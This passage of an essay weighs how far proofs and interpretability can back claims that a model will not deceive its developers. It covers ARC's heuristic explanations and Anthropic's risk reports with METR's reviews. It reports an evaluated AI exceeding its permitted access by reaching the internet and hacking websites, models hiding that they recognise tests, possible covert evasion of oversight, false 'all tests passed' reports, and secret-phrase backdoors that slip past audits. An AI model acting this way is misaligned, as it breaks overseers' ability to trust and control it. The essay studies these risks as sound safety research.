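Suppose a company's deception feature has passed all of these checks, and someone then proves a theorem about it. C is the part of the model that is supposed to plan deception, a(x) is the feature's highest activation on input x, and the theorem is

for every input x in D, a(x) ≤ θ

In other words, the feature stays off for every input in the domain. The company would like to announce that the model will not deceive its developers, but that takes four more premises:

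- Concept: whenever C plans to deceive the developers, a(x) is above θ.
- No bypass: whenever the model deceives its developers, C planned it.
- Coverage: D contains every input the model receives in use.
- Persistence: the theorem is still true of the model people are using, including after updates.

The conclusion follows from the four premises together. If the model deceived its developers on some input, that input would be in D, C would have planned the deception, and the feature would be on, which contradicts the theorem. Without the no-bypass premise, the model could deceive its developers through a mechanism that the theorem doesn't cover.

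| Step | What a proof could supply | What rests on evidence or judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem | All of it in principle, but so far only for small networks and single layers | The proof tools and the description of the computer's arithmetic |
| Concept | Nothing until someone defines deception formally | What counts as deception, and tests on models known to deceive |
| No bypass | That the model cannot produce certain formally described outputs without C | Whether every deceptive output fits the description |
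| Coverage | That D contains every text up to some length | Which inputs to leave out if the theorem is false for some texts |
| Persistence | A new proof after each update | Whether anyone repeats the proof, and on the right version |

The company could guarantee coverage by letting D be every text the model can read. But D would include requests to write dialogue for a con artist. A feature that tracks deception in general would activate on these requests, and the theorem would be false. Leaving out fiction would require a definition of fiction, and a model could deceive its developers in a text that fits the definition.

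The persistence premise has to cover updates, because companies change their models' weights. Persistence is much easier to establish if the weights never change, because a program can compare the deployed file with the one in the proof.

How much the theorem adds depends on the other premises. Suppose the company is 90% confident in each of the five steps and treats them as independent. Its confidence that the whole argument is sound is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Proving the theorem raises this to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the company were only 30% confident that there is no bypass, the proof would raise the total from about 20% to 22%. The model could still be honest if a premise were false, so the company's confidence that the model is honest could be higher than these figures.

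### Proving things about the world

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a different kind of theorem in a programme they called guaranteed safe AI. Its world model describes how an AI's actions affect the world, its specification describes which effects are acceptable, and its verifier checks that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The theorem is about the AI's effects on the world, so nobody has to decide what a feature represents.

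The specification still has to define deception. For an AI that runs an electricity grid, "no line carries more than its rated current" is a clear requirement, and engineers understand the physics. Deception is harder to specify because it depends on what people believe. To detect it, a world model would have to predict what the developers will conclude from each message and whether that conclusion is true.

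Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that people can't specify the physical world well enough for such guarantees. The history of verified software gives him some support. Even seL4's formal model of a small, documented computer left out interrupts that one board sent, and nobody has a comparable model of a hospital or a stock market.

But an incomplete model can still be safe if it errs by allowing too much behavior. The seL4 proof allows user programs to do anything, so it holds even if the team understands them badly. A world model could likewise allow for any human response to a message, but then almost no message would be provably safe, since someone might respond by doing something terrible. Such broad assumptions seem workable for an AI that opens and closes factory valves, but would leave a general assistant very little it could do.

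### Verifying the software around a model

Some people who want to use formal methods for AI safety have given up on proving things about networks, partly because of the computation required. If the computation needed for a proof grows with the cube of a network's width, a network 100 times as wide takes a million times as much computation to verify. Instead, they would verify the ordinary software around the model, such as the programs that control remote access to a company's computers.

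One version of this idea lets a model affect the world only by submitting code and a proof that the code meets a specification written by people. This version doesn't need the chain of premises about features, because the proof has to be valid whatever the model's motives are. However, a model with harmful motives would have a reason to search the specification for gaps like the one in the ladder function's specification. Hardware can also leak information in ways that the proof does not cover. In addition, specifications are much easier to write for a function that computes an answer than for a program that changes files or sends messages. Supporters therefore tend to describe verified software as one layer of defence among several.

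That layer would be useful now. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that the AI in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. Engineers know how to specify that a program in the test environment cannot reach the internet. That property could still fail because of a wrong assumption about the network equipment, but nobody would have to argue about what it means.

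### Smaller promises about the network

Some interpretability researchers still want proofs about networks, but of narrower properties. People can prove that one routine in a web browser never writes outside its own memory, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash. Similar claims about a language model might be that, on a limited set of inputs, it never produces a token from a certain list, or that one circuit cannot affect the output unless a particular guard feature is on. If such a claim is false, a verifier can sometimes find an input that shows why, which developers can use to fix the model.

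Consider a model that writes software and reports on its own work. A company might try to prove that

for every transcript x in D, if the test program reported a failure, the model's next message does not contain "all tests passed"

This theorem rules out one kind of lie completely. It also makes the no-bypass premise unnecessary, because a second mechanism that could produce those words would make the theorem false. The theorem does not refer to features, so a mislabeled feature cannot make it misleading. Interpretability would help only in finding the proof, as it did for Gross and colleagues' accuracy bounds.

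The model could still write "everything works now". The company could add that phrase and others to the list, but the list would never include every way of saying something false. Proofs of this kind are best for harms that people can recognise from the text alone, and deception usually isn't one of them.

### Assuming there is no hidden structure

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the alignment theory nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to account for every way parts of a network could interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst case for that term.

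ARC argues more generally that a lack of structure is hard to prove. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, as they would be if the digits behaved like random ones, but nobody has proved it.

The no-bypass premise is also a claim that some structure is absent. ARC gives an example from image recognition, in which one neuron detects curves and passes its result to a later curve detector. A proof about the later neuron based on this connection would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal. Researchers usually assume there is no such detector unless someone finds one.

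ARC wants to make that kind of assumption systematic. A heuristic explanation is a best guess that takes into account the structure people have pointed out and treats everything else as random. Anyone can overturn it by pointing out more structure. ARC produced one for the small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. This explanation got much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs had, because it approximated the error terms instead of bounding them.

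To judge such explanations, ARC counts surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so correctly guessing a coin flip is worth one bit. The total for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation itself relies on. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves use the same inputs and meet at a final gate. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for all 256 combinations of inputs.

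| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip, which gives 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs is true three quarters of the time, so noticing the OR makes each output less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates raises the chance of a true output only to about 78%, and describing it takes 15 bits, so the total barely changes. In the last pattern, one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other. The output is therefore "A or not A", which is always true, so no surprise remains and the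 explanation is a proof.

Other heuristic explanations never become proofs, and their default assumption is risky for safety. For example, the hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 only if they all have the same sign. If the signs are random, as a heuristic explanation assumes by default, the chance of that is less than one in 10²⁹, and the explanation would treat it as impossible. But someone could train a model so that a secret phrase gives all hundred errors the same sign, and this is the kind of hidden structure a safety auditor is looking for.

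ARC's proposed answer is to fit the explanation during training, so that it can account for whatever training puts into the model, including a backdoor. Comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced a behaviour would then indicate whether there is more to find. In the example, the circuit's designer knew that nothing was left to find because he had made one half at random and derived the other from it. ARC describes the version for real networks as a plan and leaves out many details of how it would work.

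Even if the plan succeeds, someone still has to specify which property to check. Mechanistic anomaly detection, one of the uses ARC suggests, requires less specification. It raises an alarm when the usual explanation of a model's behaviour does not account for what the model has just done, so nobody has to define deception to use it. However, it would miss any deception that was already common when the explanation was fitted, and it would flag harmless behaviour that was new.

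### How Anthropic uses evidence from internals

AI companies already make claims about alignment, and Anthropic has published a series of detailed ones. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic also published two reviews of the report, one internal and one it commissioned from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose.

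Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in early 2026, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates each of its four general claims:

| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Does METR agree? | METR's rating of the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models from its current training are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Yes | Sufficient |
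| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Yes | Sufficient |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Yes | Significant issues |

Interpretability is one of four sources for the claim that no evidence was found, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and outside testing. METR could easily agree with that claim because it only describes the result of a search. The result is reassuring only if Opus 4.6 could not have hidden its goals, which METR doubted.

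A short calculation shows how much depends on it. Let p be the probability, before the assessment, that a model has dangerous goals, and let m be the probability that the assessment misses them. If harmless models always pass, the probability that a model which passed has dangerous goals is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability p that a model is dangerous is 5% before an assessment. If the assessment misses one dangerous model in ten, a pass lowers that probability to about 0.5%. If it misses eight in ten, a pass lowers it only to about 4%. Looking inside the model is valuable if it reduces the miss rate m, which it might do when a model behaves well because it detects that people are watching.

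Anthropic has used some of its interpretability work this way. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looked in Claude Mythos's activations for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so, then suppressed those representations to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic's researchers have also trained networks to describe internal states in ordinary English. When they audited Opus 4.6, these descriptions suggested in some cases that the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it, and the researchers looked for confirmation with other methods.

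These experiments are relevant to coverage because they help show whether good behaviour in tests would continue in real use. They are subject to the same errors as other claims about features. If behaviour stays the same after suppression, the test may not have been the reason the model behaved well, or the model may represent tests in some other way that the researchers didn't suppress.

### What METR objected to in March

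METR agreed that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Several of its objections concern the premises in the chain above, although nobody had proved a theorem.

Anthropic never said, even roughly, how often or in what way a model would have to misbehave before the company would conclude that it had dangerous goals, so it is unclear what result would have refuted the claim. METR also wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. The main evidence on the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

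On coverage, METR expected models to recognise that Anthropic's scenarios were artificial, and it wanted a much deeper study of how that affected their behaviour. It also pointed to some less serious misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, which suggests that the assessment could have missed other things.

On persistence, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good record to count in favour of the newer one. After seeing private information about the changes in scale and training, METR thought the changes might be too large to support that argument. Anthropic listed the conditions under which its assessment would apply to later models, and METR suggested adding the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale.

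In April, Anthropic (2026) released a risk update about Claude Mythos Preview, then narrowed some of its claims three days later. The revision clarified that a test by simulated attackers had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. It also limited some statements about future risk to failures like those already seen in that model. A formal statement would have had to include both limits from the start.

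### The August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal-use model called Model 2, defines misalignment in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Full understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

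This definition of internal misalignment sensibly includes scheming that leaves no trace in the output. But no verifier could use it, because it depends on what a person would think after seeing something nobody can yet see. Mowshowitz would also require the person to find the computation unjustified on reflection, since breaking a rule is sometimes right.

People can disagree about whether a model is misaligned even when they know what it did. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress that some hacking by Claude was best explained by a misconfiguration and was not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that statement.

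The August report divides misalignment into three types: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and limited to certain contexts. For each type, it breaks the risk into

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that nobody prevents

Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that it is useful, since nobody can measure most of its terms. The formula does show that a proof could help most with misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic is less confident about that kind than about severe, pervasive misalignment, which it considers very unlikely to have gone unnoticed because it would appear in many situations. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's arguments about the context-specific kind weak and mostly appeals to experience.

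Tests are bad at finding rare triggers. If one conversation in a million sets off a harmful behaviour, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a conversation. A theorem about every input in a domain would cover any trigger in that domain, whether or not a test would have found it. This coverage is the most valuable thing a proof could add, although the theorem would need to prove a suitable property.

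Evidence from internals could also support the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's oversight. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Much of the evidence for this claim comes from tests of whether models can reason or act in ways that their written reasoning doesn't reveal. A reliable way to read a model's internal states would provide a separate check. Mowshowitz found the English descriptions of those states somewhat reassuring.

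Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz, who leaned towards "medium", pointed out that these words have no strict definitions.

METR reviewed the report again in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's check. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far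 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Claims that someone could check

None of the four general claims about Opus 4.6 or the eight main claims in the August report is a formal statement about a model's internals. No other laboratory seems to have publicly based a safety claim on one either. Interpretability has so far been one source of evidence among several for claims that use the words "unlikely" and "low".

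Anthropic plans to give interpretability a larger role. It aims to carry out alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability before its models can greatly speed up AI research. Success would be easier to judge if the company said in advance which findings would count against a model. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable and sufficient for the most important failures that behavioural tests miss.

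The lack of checkable claims extends well beyond interpretability. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk about outsiders verifying companies' safety claims, because companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is also hard to tell whether training simply taught it to do well on benchmarks.

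Companies could fix part of this without proving anything. Before an assessment, they could write down the property, the domain, the threshold and the result that would change their minds, and give them to a reviewer. Had Anthropic done this, METR could have checked whether the misbehaviour it found in Opus 4.6 exceeded a threshold set in advance. If METR is right that the risk is low because models have limited ability, the need for such evidence will grow as models improve and that protection disappears.
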